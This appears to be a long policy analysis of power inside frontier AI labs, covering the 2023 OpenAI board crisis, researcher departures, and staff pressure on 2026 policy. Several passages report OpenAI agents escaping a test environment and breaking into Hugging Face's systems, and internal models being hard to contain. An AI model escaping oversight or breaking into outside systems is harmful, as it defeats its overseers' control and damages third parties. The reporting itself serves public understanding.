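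Fear that a company will collapse reinforces itself, as in a bank run. Depositors who think a bank is sound may still withdraw their money because they expect others to, and the bank then fails. An OpenAI employee who would have been happy to work for Shear had little reason to stay if everyone else was leaving. Each new signature made collapse look more likely, which gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. The 97 percent figure is therefore poor evidence of how many employees were loyal to Altman, since some may have signed only because they expected their colleagues to leave.

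The witnesses are not a representative sample, however. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell all later left OpenAI and may therefore play down how much they once supported Altman. Some of the other signers were probably devoted to him.

The staff's threat to leave was much more credible because they could go to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, built the supercomputers on which it trained its models, and held a license to its technology. If Altman had started a new company, his researchers might have waited a year or more for enough chips. At Microsoft they could probably have continued similar work fairly soon.

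Nadella said he had hoped to "hang on to the band". He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting their own company. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI while preparing to hire its people if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. WIRED reported that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for a new board and vetoed at least two. Nadella described their input as suggestions.

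Microsoft could not dictate the result on its own. It had no say in the dismissal, and on Sunday night the directors chose Shear despite knowing that Nadella was unhappy. They gave in two days later, after Microsoft made its offer, hundreds of employees said they would accept it, and Sutskever abandoned the other three directors. These events happened too close together for anyone to say how much each one mattered. Murati had told Altman on Sunday night that sending the board an employee letter "wouldn't matter". She seems to have been wrong, though the letter might have mattered less without Microsoft's offer.

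Fear of collapse therefore seems to be the best explanation, and Microsoft's offer made a collapse plausible. The board's silence left it with few defenders, and the share sale probably led some employees to sign the letter. Altman mattered mostly because he was the one person the staff and investors could quickly agree on.

### One leader and several hundred employees

Altman's formal authority was fragile enough for four directors to end it. His influence over the next few days came from his relationships with employees, investors and Nadella, which the directors could not take away. Those relationships can be valuable, but they are different from frontier AI expertise. Another popular executive with the same backers might have inspired a similar revolt.

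Perhaps someone else could also have held the company together. Murati knew the technology, had the trust of the staff, and immediately became interim chief executive. If she had defended the board's decision, many employees might have waited to hear more. Toner evidently believed this, but she had a reason to, since otherwise the board's decision had no chance of working.

Sutskever's experience is more useful for judging how much power scarce skill gives a person. He was one of the most respected AI researchers in the world, and he helped lead the dismissal. He defended it at a staff meeting on the first day, but within three days nearly all his colleagues opposed it. He could perhaps have done great damage by resigning, but he could not make the staff accept his judgment about who should run the company. OpenAI carried on after he resigned in May 2024.

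If a small core makes the main training decisions, the three researchers who quit on Friday may have mattered more to OpenAI's next model than hundreds of the employees who later signed the letter. But by leaving together, those hundreds could have stopped nearly all of OpenAI's other work, which none of them could have done alone. Nadella spent part of those days assuring Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and the customers would have had reason to worry if nobody had been left to run the systems.

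The letter is good evidence that OpenAI could not have withstood losing nearly all its staff, which is true of most companies. It is much weaker evidence of how few departures would have crippled OpenAI, because almost nobody left. Signing a conditional threat is easy, and some signatories might have reconsidered after seeing a Microsoft contract, while others might have gone to Google or xAI. Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because she worried that OpenAI would lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk.

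The conditions were also unusually good for collective action. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees, they had one simple demand, and Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Employees at a lab of 5,000 would find it much harder to organize in a weekend, and harder to find an employer that could hire them all and already had the right to use their work.

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI also suggest that tacit knowledge mattered. According to Piedmont Exedra, they covered "know-how" as well as technology, and gave Microsoft the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI. Companies do not usually seek such a right if the documents contain everything they need. Yet Courthouse News reports that Nadella thought Microsoft would still have a position in AI if OpenAI imploded: "It all just doesn't disappear." He seems to have believed that Microsoft could keep using what it had, but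 would be better off with the people who could make the next version. He may equally have wanted to keep those people away from competitors.

### Who decided, and where the government was

Four directors removed Sam Altman, and a few executives, investors and Microsoft managers then joined with OpenAI's employees to reinstate him. All of them were private parties. Chatham House, a London think tank, published *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* on November 21, 2023, before anyone knew the outcome. It argued that the real lesson was that "a tiny cadre of technology leaders", large companies and venture capitalists controlled what might be the defining technology of the century, while regulation and public oversight lagged behind.

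The article was right that the public was absent. It was less convincing in presenting the fight as one between idealistic governance and commercial pressure, in which OpenAI chose speed over caution. Commercial pressure did help Altman return, but the directors' testimony about why they dismissed him mostly concerned honesty and oversight, and Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". "A tiny cadre" also describes the dismissal better than the return, which depended on several hundred employees, though they hardly represented the public either.

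The testimony and the main press accounts describe no US government involvement during the five days. The closest thing to it was an OpenAI representative asking Will Hurd for help. Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, had left OpenAI's board that year and no longer held public office. Competition and securities regulators took an interest afterwards.

The government would have had few tools to intervene. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but it gave officials no say over who ran the companies. Antitrust officials would probably have reviewed a merger with Anthropic. They might have had no chance to review Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff before it happened, because hiring hundreds of people individually is not normally an acquisition, even if it moves most of a company's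 expertise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, might have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets, but that would have been difficult in the five days between Altman's dismissal and the agreement for his return.

A collapse would have done much less harm to the United States than to OpenAI. Microsoft, Google and xAI, the likeliest new employers, are all American companies, so most of the expertise would have stayed in the country, though the moves would have disrupted work for some months. The more serious risk might have been to security. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, and nearly everyone with access to its models and methods was thinking about leaving. There is no sign that anyone stole anything, but the turmoil gave foreign intelligence services an unusually good opportunity to approach unhappy employees.

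Such a week would also matter more to a government that relied on the lab's models for its own work. Officials could prepare for one without having the power to choose chief executives. They could require a frontier lab to tell a named agency promptly when its leadership changes, and to keep its head of security in place, with clear authority over the model weights, while a dispute continues. They could also specify in government contracts who must keep a service running. These rules would interfere very little with research. They would not have prevented the events of 2023, and it is not obvious that a government should want to stop a board from dismissing its chief executive.

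In March 2024 the outside investigation concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined OpenAI's board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI did not release a written report of the investigation. Campbell testified that she was concerned because the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

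In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. He had led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command until earlier that year. Few people know more about how states break into computer networks, so he could be very useful in protecting model weights. He also knows which officials to contact in Washington. But like any director, he has duties to OpenAI, and his appointment did not give the government a board seat, a vote or a right to information.

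By May 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman. The for-profit company's board consisted of the same people without Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. Murati, by then running her own AI company, said she worried less about any one leader's character than about the lack of structural checks on the few people who make important decisions across the industry, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*.

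The board can still dismiss Altman, so it remains a formal check on him. But directors would now be foolish to try without first securing a successor whom the staff would accept, preparing a public explanation, and finding out what Microsoft would do.

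## What happened when top researchers changed companies

Almost nobody left OpenAI during the 2023 crisis, so the crisis does not show how much a lab loses when researchers leave or how much their next employer gains. Three other cases are more informative: the departures that created Anthropic, Meta's attempt to hire a leading team by offering very high pay, and the loss of researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company.

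### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 after disagreements about the company's direction and whether its leaders could be trusted. About a dozen colleagues followed over the next few months, and the group started Anthropic in 2021. Its seven co-founders are Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

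Few groups had more relevant experience than Anthropic's early staff. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and at least eight of them soon worked at Anthropic, including Brown, the first author. Kaplan and McCandlish had led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model's error rate falls as its size, training data and compute grow.

Their first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. This was enough to start, because the final training run for GPT-3 had probably cost less than $10 million. By December 2021 Anthropic had published research on a model with 52 billion weights, about 30 percent the size of GPT-3. It released its first Claude chatbot in March 2023. Amazon and Google then invested billions and supplied chips, and in October 2025 Google agreed to provide up to a million of them.

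By late 2026 Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index that October to give equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58 points, and in November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

Anthropic's first year is the best evidence of how much capability moves with people. The founders had left OpenAI's code and computers behind, and they still built a competent large model within months, so much of the capability must have gone with them. But because they left together, nobody can tell whether it depended on one or two of them or on the whole group. Anthropic's position in 2026 is weaker evidence, since by then it also had thousands of other employees and an enormous amount of compute.

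Anthropic is also an unusually successful example. Adept and Inflection, both founded in 2022, each had well-known researchers and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither stayed near the frontier. In 2024, Amazon hired Adept's leaders and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Unlike Anthropic when it started, Meta already had chips, cash and a large research staff, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. That June it paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. In July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new superintelligence lab in a memo that named 11 key recruits, according to *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. By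 August there were more than 50 recruits, according to press reports.

The pay offers were widely reported, but their size is uncertain. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay. Meta replied that only a few leadership jobs came with packages of that size, and that the $100 million was total compensation. Both had reasons to misrepresent the offers, since Altman wanted to keep his staff and Meta had thousands of employees who were not getting such offers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) mentions reports of packages worth hundreds of millions and even billions of dollars. The contracts are not public, and such packages usually consist largely of stock that employees receive over several years.

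Even if the highest pay figures are right, the recruits may have been replaceable. Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States over three years on developing superintelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Fifty recruits at $100 million each would cost $5 billion, less than 1 percent of that, and the average was probably far lower. A researcher who made $50 billion worth of compute 1 percent more useful would be worth $500 million to the company. An employer with enough chips can therefore justify paying an extraordinary salary to someone only slightly better than the next candidate.

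The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta announced a more capable series that October in *Muse Wonder* (2026), which describes how the company rebuilt its methods from scratch over 14 months. Meta trained the new models at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

How well this worked depends on the test. In September, a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the old Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). On the new index, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Muse Wonder at 44, 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Competitors had released stronger models in between, and the new index relies more on private tests, which developers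 cannot prepare for as easily. The 44 may also understate what Meta can do, because it is the score for the standard Muse Wonder, not the fuller version, Muse Wonder Full.

Llama 4 shows that chips and money alone were not enough. Meta did much better after the hiring campaign, but it is unclear how much the recruits contributed, because Meta also changed its leadership, rebuilt its software and added compute. Other labs had meanwhile published good methods for training reasoning models, so Meta's existing staff might have made much of the improvement without the recruits.

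Some of the recruits did not stay long. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 in Zuckerberg's memo, left in August 2026 to start a company. Andrew Tulloch, reportedly among the best-paid employees in the industry, left in September. He waited to leave until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and a family of open models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). High pay can bring a team together for one project but may not keep it together afterward.

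### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company had about 30 people, most of them from OpenAI. In July 2025, before it had a product, it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman call this the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history.

Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta late that year. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three of its former researchers from the company: Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Murati said she had dismissed Zoph, and the two companies disagreed about the circumstances of his departure. Two more departures were reported within a day. In July Lilian Weng also left, citing exhaustion, and reportedly joined OpenAI soon after. Four co-founders had left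 within a year, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

Kahn and Goldman offer several explanations for the January departures. A new company cannot match the cash that Meta, Google or OpenAI can pay, and its stock is a riskier bet. It may struggle to get enough chips, because the established labs buy so many that suppliers serve them first. Thinking Machines had also released only one product, a tool for adapting other developers' models, and some employees were unsure what it planned to build. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff thought money mattered most, but also suggested that OpenAI wanted to damage the company's fundraising. If so, OpenAI may have valued taking the three researchers from Murati more than the work they would do.

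Thinking Machines continued its work after the January departures. Murati immediately appointed Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, to replace Zoph. Six months later, in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model that the company had trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text. The model has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion at a time. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports discussions of an investment that would value the company at $40 billion or more.

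Inkling is not a frontier model, and the company did not pretend otherwise, as Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, points out. A shortage of compute could explain this as well as a shortage of talent. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token, so Inkling's pre-training needed about

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Outside estimates of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 are about twice that. The comparison leaves out post-training, and better methods now achieve more with the same compute. Even so, a company that pre-trains with less compute than OpenAI used four years earlier would probably trail the leaders, however good its team.

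So Thinking Machines could finish a large model without Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. They may have shaped it before they left, though, and it might have been better or finished sooner if they had stayed.

### OpenAI after most of its founders left

Only three of OpenAI's eleven founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, were still there at the end of 2024. Three of the others have worked at Anthropic, including Andrej Karpathy, who joined in May 2026. OpenAI lost the GPT-3 researchers in 2020 and 2021, Ilya Sutskever and Murati in 2024, and several contributors to its reasoning models when Meta recruited them in 2025.

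Yet OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, four months after Sutskever left, although he had worked on related ideas before leaving. In October 2026, its GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new index, one point behind Anthropic's best model at the time.

The number of founders who left OpenAI overstates the loss, because several left years before the company trained a large language model. The more important departures were spread over several years, which gave OpenAI time to promote and hire replacements. It also still had colleagues who had worked with those who left and knew many of the same things. The departures helped create a strong competitor, but OpenAI stayed at the frontier.

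Google may provide another test of whether losing top researchers hurts a company. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic the same week. Four months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of everyone else. Shazeer had probably influenced that model before he left, so any damage may not show until the next one.

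### People against compute

| | Anthropic | Meta's superintelligence lab | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people at the start | About a dozen, all from OpenAI | 11 named, reportedly over 50 in all, from several companies | About 30, mostly from OpenAI |
| Did the team stay together? | All seven co-founders were still there in early 2026 | Several prominent recruits left within about a year | Four co-founders left within a year |
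| Money and compute | $124 million at first, billions from 2023 | Far more than the other two had at the start | About $2 billion at first |
| Time | Nearly six years | About 16 months | About 17 months to its first large model |
| Result | 65 | 44, with the fuller version unscored | A model below the frontier |

Anthropic had the most stable team, but it also had the most time, and by 2026 it had far more money and compute than Thinking Machines. With three cases and at least five possible causes, the scores cannot show which mattered most. Time alone could explain a lot of the difference in scores. Anthropic took about two years to release its first chatbot, while Meta's new lab released a model in less than a year.

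OpenAI's recovery from repeated departures and Inkling both fit the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute matters most at the frontier. The researchers' own choices also fit it, if Kahn and Goldman are right that a shortage of chips helped push people out of new companies. So does Sutskever's career since OpenAI. He raised $1 billion for his own lab, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, but by January 2026 it had not released a model and his co-founder Daniel Gross had left for Meta. The lack of a product is not necessarily a failure, though, because Sutskever had said he might release nothing until he made a fundamental breakthrough.

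However, Meta had plenty of compute when it released Llama 4. On the new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 to Muse Wonder's 44, and Moonshot almost certainly has a small fraction of Meta's chips. Kahn and Goldman note that Moonshot and DeepSeek do not compete with the American labs for the same staff. This may have helped them keep their teams, and it also means a company can get close to the frontier without hiring from OpenAI or Google.

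The two explanations are also hard to separate because researchers attract the money that buys compute. Investors gave Anthropic $124 million and Thinking Machines $2 billion mainly because of who worked there. A study that attributes a lab's performance to compute may therefore be picking up the effect of the researchers whose reputations helped raise the money for it. Compute also attracts researchers, who prefer labs with enough chips for their experiments.

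On balance, researchers who change companies bring capability with them, but mostly when they move in groups, and it fades unless they soon get a lot of compute. An experienced team of perhaps a dozen can save a new lab a year or more of mistakes. One famous researcher probably adds much less, at least at a lab that already has a good team. A whole pre-training group moving between two labs with similar compute would be a better test, but none of these moves comes close to that.

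A new team also needs far more money for training than Anthropic did in 2021. Twelve people who resigned from a frontier lab today could know much more than Anthropic's founders did and still be unable to catch up without backing from a very rich company or government.

### Where teams choose to work

None of these moves took capability out of the United States. They probably strengthened the country, which now has Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Officials therefore have little reason to stop researchers from moving between American companies. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Without that rule, Anthropic's founders might have had to wait or go somewhere else.

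If capability moves with teams, a country's lead depends on where those teams choose to work. Anthropic's founders left their employer because they distrusted its leaders, while the researchers who left Thinking Machines seem to have wanted money, chips or a clearer plan. A foreign government could offer any of these. A wealthy state could afford $5 billion, the high estimate of Meta's pay bill, though that is a large sum for a company. To keep researchers, the United States relies mostly on good colleagues, plentiful chips, valuable stock, and visas that let people stay.

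If AI capability depends mainly on compute, access to chips matters more than researchers' resignations. Limits on chip exports would then also reduce what a foreign employer gains by hiring American-trained researchers, because they would struggle to build a frontier model without enough chips.

Since teams and chips both seem to matter, the most damaging move would be a whole team going to a country with large new data centers but few people who have trained a big model. China has many capable researchers and fewer advanced chips, so it would gain less from a dozen more experts, though their unpublished methods could still be valuable.

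An agency watching for such a move should pay more attention to a lab's pre-training group than to its best-known researchers, and should look for several people leaving at once. Researchers often follow colleagues to a new company. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on protein prediction at Google, followed him to Anthropic, according to 新智元.

Moves within the country also create a security risk. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in January 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). There is no suggestion that he took anything improperly, but people can't forget what they learned at a previous job. As experienced people spread across more companies, an attacker could get more of the field's unpublished methods from whichever company has the weakest security.

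## How researchers and chief executives steered company policy in 2026

Researchers can use their scarcity to influence companies without changing jobs. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs, shaping company policy and complicating negotiations with Washington. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best people. If so, staff can influence a company without making threats, because executives try to guess what would make employees leave.

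Staff influence on company policy is hard to prove. Companies changed several policies in 2026 after staff objected to them, but executives were also reacting to security incidents and an approaching election. Better evidence would be an internal record, an executive's own account of the decision, or a change that nothing else explains well.

### The petition on pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the US government. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, so the signers asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated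 AI development". The world lacks a way to slow down, and they wanted one developed rather than an immediate pause.

The petition had 1,134 signers on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon reached 1,171. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of them, about 9 percent of the roughly 4,500 people who worked there in March. By comparison, more than 95 percent of the company's employees signed the 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman.

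OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition almost immediately. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, quotes both companies' posts. Anthropic noted that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. OpenAI explained that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would have to control the pace. The week before, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

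The push came from executives as well as staff, since many of the thousand employees who signed ran the two companies. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led international body that could slow the industry if necessary. Some executives had reached this position before their staff, or at least at the same time.

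Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition, but Mark Zuckerberg opposed its approach the same day, arguing that predictions of doom and centralized control were more dangerous. The companies' positions therefore followed their leaders' views more closely than their researchers' signatures.

Staff may have had more influence on the idea itself. A letter by former OpenAI researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* credits Wang with coining the term "pacing". Amodei later used the term in the title of his most important announcement of the year.

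### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making models behave as intended), also replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

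Nobody has suggested that Anthropic's models suffered because Coxon left. His influence came from his credibility as an insider and the size of his audience, which a less skilled employee could also have had. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's warnings and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he already favored regulation, so the warnings probably gave him an opportunity to act more than they persuaded him. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the bill, which has not become law.

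There is no good evidence that the resignation changed Anthropic's policy. The company did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. It had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but Coxon evidently did not think it was.

### OpenAI and the state bills

OpenAI changed its positions on bills in two states in 2026. In Illinois, it first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees expressed disappointment. Within weeks, OpenAI had dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

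OpenAI endorsed four California bills on September 9, the day after Coxon's posts. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, explained why in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Two of the bills concerned outside scrutiny of AI companies. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. The other two covered children's use of companion chatbots and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously not endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

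OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI has plenty of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it is advancing. Both sides have reasons to give a slanted account, since employees like to think that speaking up worked and managers may not want to encourage more of it.

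OpenAI's explanation fits the California case fairly well. By September the company had seen its agents attack Hugging Face and had tested Astra, a much more capable model. Coxon is very unlikely to have caused the endorsements, since a company is unlikely to reverse itself on several bills in a day, and OpenAI had already signaled support for the chatbot bill. Pachocki may have had more influence. Lehane cited a recent essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution" about AI that improves itself. But Pachocki is a senior executive as well as a researcher, so his influence came partly from his position.

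The explanation does not fit Illinois well. The legislature's regular session ends in May, so OpenAI almost certainly switched from supporting a liability shield to supporting tougher safety rules before either the Hugging Face attack or Astra. A few weeks of technical progress do not usually cause such a reversal. Staff pressure is a more plausible cause, although OpenAI might have dropped the shield anyway because it was hard to defend in public.

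OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change, because it expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. Lehane described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress can later turn into a national law. He wanted the strictest requirements to apply only to a handful of well-funded labs. The four California bills OpenAI endorsed had already passed the legislature, so its support could affect only the governor's decision.

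OpenAI's two explanations are harder to separate than the spokesperson implied. Executives learn what the technology can do largely from the researchers who build and test it. A researcher who presents an alarming test result is both reporting facts and making a case, and an executive who then changes a policy may honestly believe that the facts alone persuaded them.

### Greg Brockman's donation

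Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Brockman and his wife, Anna, initially promised the group $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

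Some OpenAI employees objected when the company's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the political group Leading the Future. On June 1 the company tried to distance itself from the group. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Transformer doubted that the two were so separate. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, had endorsed SB 315 soon after OpenAI did. The group may have coordinated with OpenAI, or it may only have been following a company whose president helped fund it.

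The dispute continued after the statement. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to oppose Brockman's side. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

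Staff helped to cause this change more clearly than any other in 2026. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) based that conclusion on internal messages, and Brockman gave his explanation directly to employees. But the reason he gave was a nuisance, not a change of mind. People outside the company had also reacted strongly, and with the election only five weeks away, a donation would have bought less than an earlier one. Staff opposition was probably a major cause, but not the only one.

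The $25 million was more than a hundred times what the seven employees had given to the other side, so persuading Brockman not to spend it was worth far more to them than their own donations. But the money was his to spend or withhold, and other donors could still replace him.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The day after the news about Brockman, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", partly in work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. In its statement to CBS News, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

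All three had been outspoken. In September Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, Korbak and colleagues said that they had followed the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to consult independent safety organizations, and that they were not the source of a leak to The Information. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and did not know what was allowed. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

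The public evidence does not show who was right. Hundreds of their colleagues signed the petition and kept their jobs, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was simply punishing dissent. But the timing was bound to frighten people, whatever the reason. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the testing nonprofit, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Staff had reason to worry if sharing information with evaluators was normal until someone decided otherwise.

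The dispute also exposes a conflict between two goals of security policy. Protecting labs' methods from foreign spies calls for strict rules about who may share what, but independent checks on dangerous models require employees to talk to evaluators, sometimes quickly. Written rules that name the approved evaluators and specify what they may see would serve both goals better than unwritten norms.

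The dismissals suggest that scarce skill protects some researchers more than others. A lab can keep training and selling models without a few of its safety researchers, at least until something goes wrong, but losing the people who run pre-training would hurt it immediately. None of the accounts from October describes anything like the 2023 mass threat to resign. OpenAI apparently judged that it could do without the three, and in the short run it was probably right.

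### Amodei delays a training run

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had formal authority over company policy that petitioners lacked, and he used it to slow the company's work. On November 30 he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

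Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but his employees' concerns may still have influenced him. Six days earlier, Axios had published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

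Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The reply suggests the delay was already under discussion when the article appeared. It is unclear whether employees persuaded Amodei or simply shared his view. The latter would not be surprising, since he had signed the petition in July.

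The delay had little effect on the wider danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps a twentieth of one company's delay of at least 42 days. This is probably because competitors kept working and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, so the exact number means little, but it supports the petition's argument that one company cannot do much by slowing down alone.

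Even so, a chief executive decided when one of the most capable models in the world would start training, and he could have chosen to start early. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he needed the government's permission for either choice. The government also had no obvious way to check whether six weeks was enough, because the best evidence about the unreleased models was inside the company.

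### A check on executives, or unaccountable influence?

The case for staff leverage is that someone has to restrain executives, and staff are better placed than most to do it. The Brookings essay calls them society's first and last line of defense. They know which safeguards might work, can act faster than legislators, and have less pride at stake in changing course. The author also thinks they have less reason to maximize the stock price at all costs. He suggests formalizing their influence, for instance by letting them elect a board representative or form a works council, which advises management on behalf of employees.

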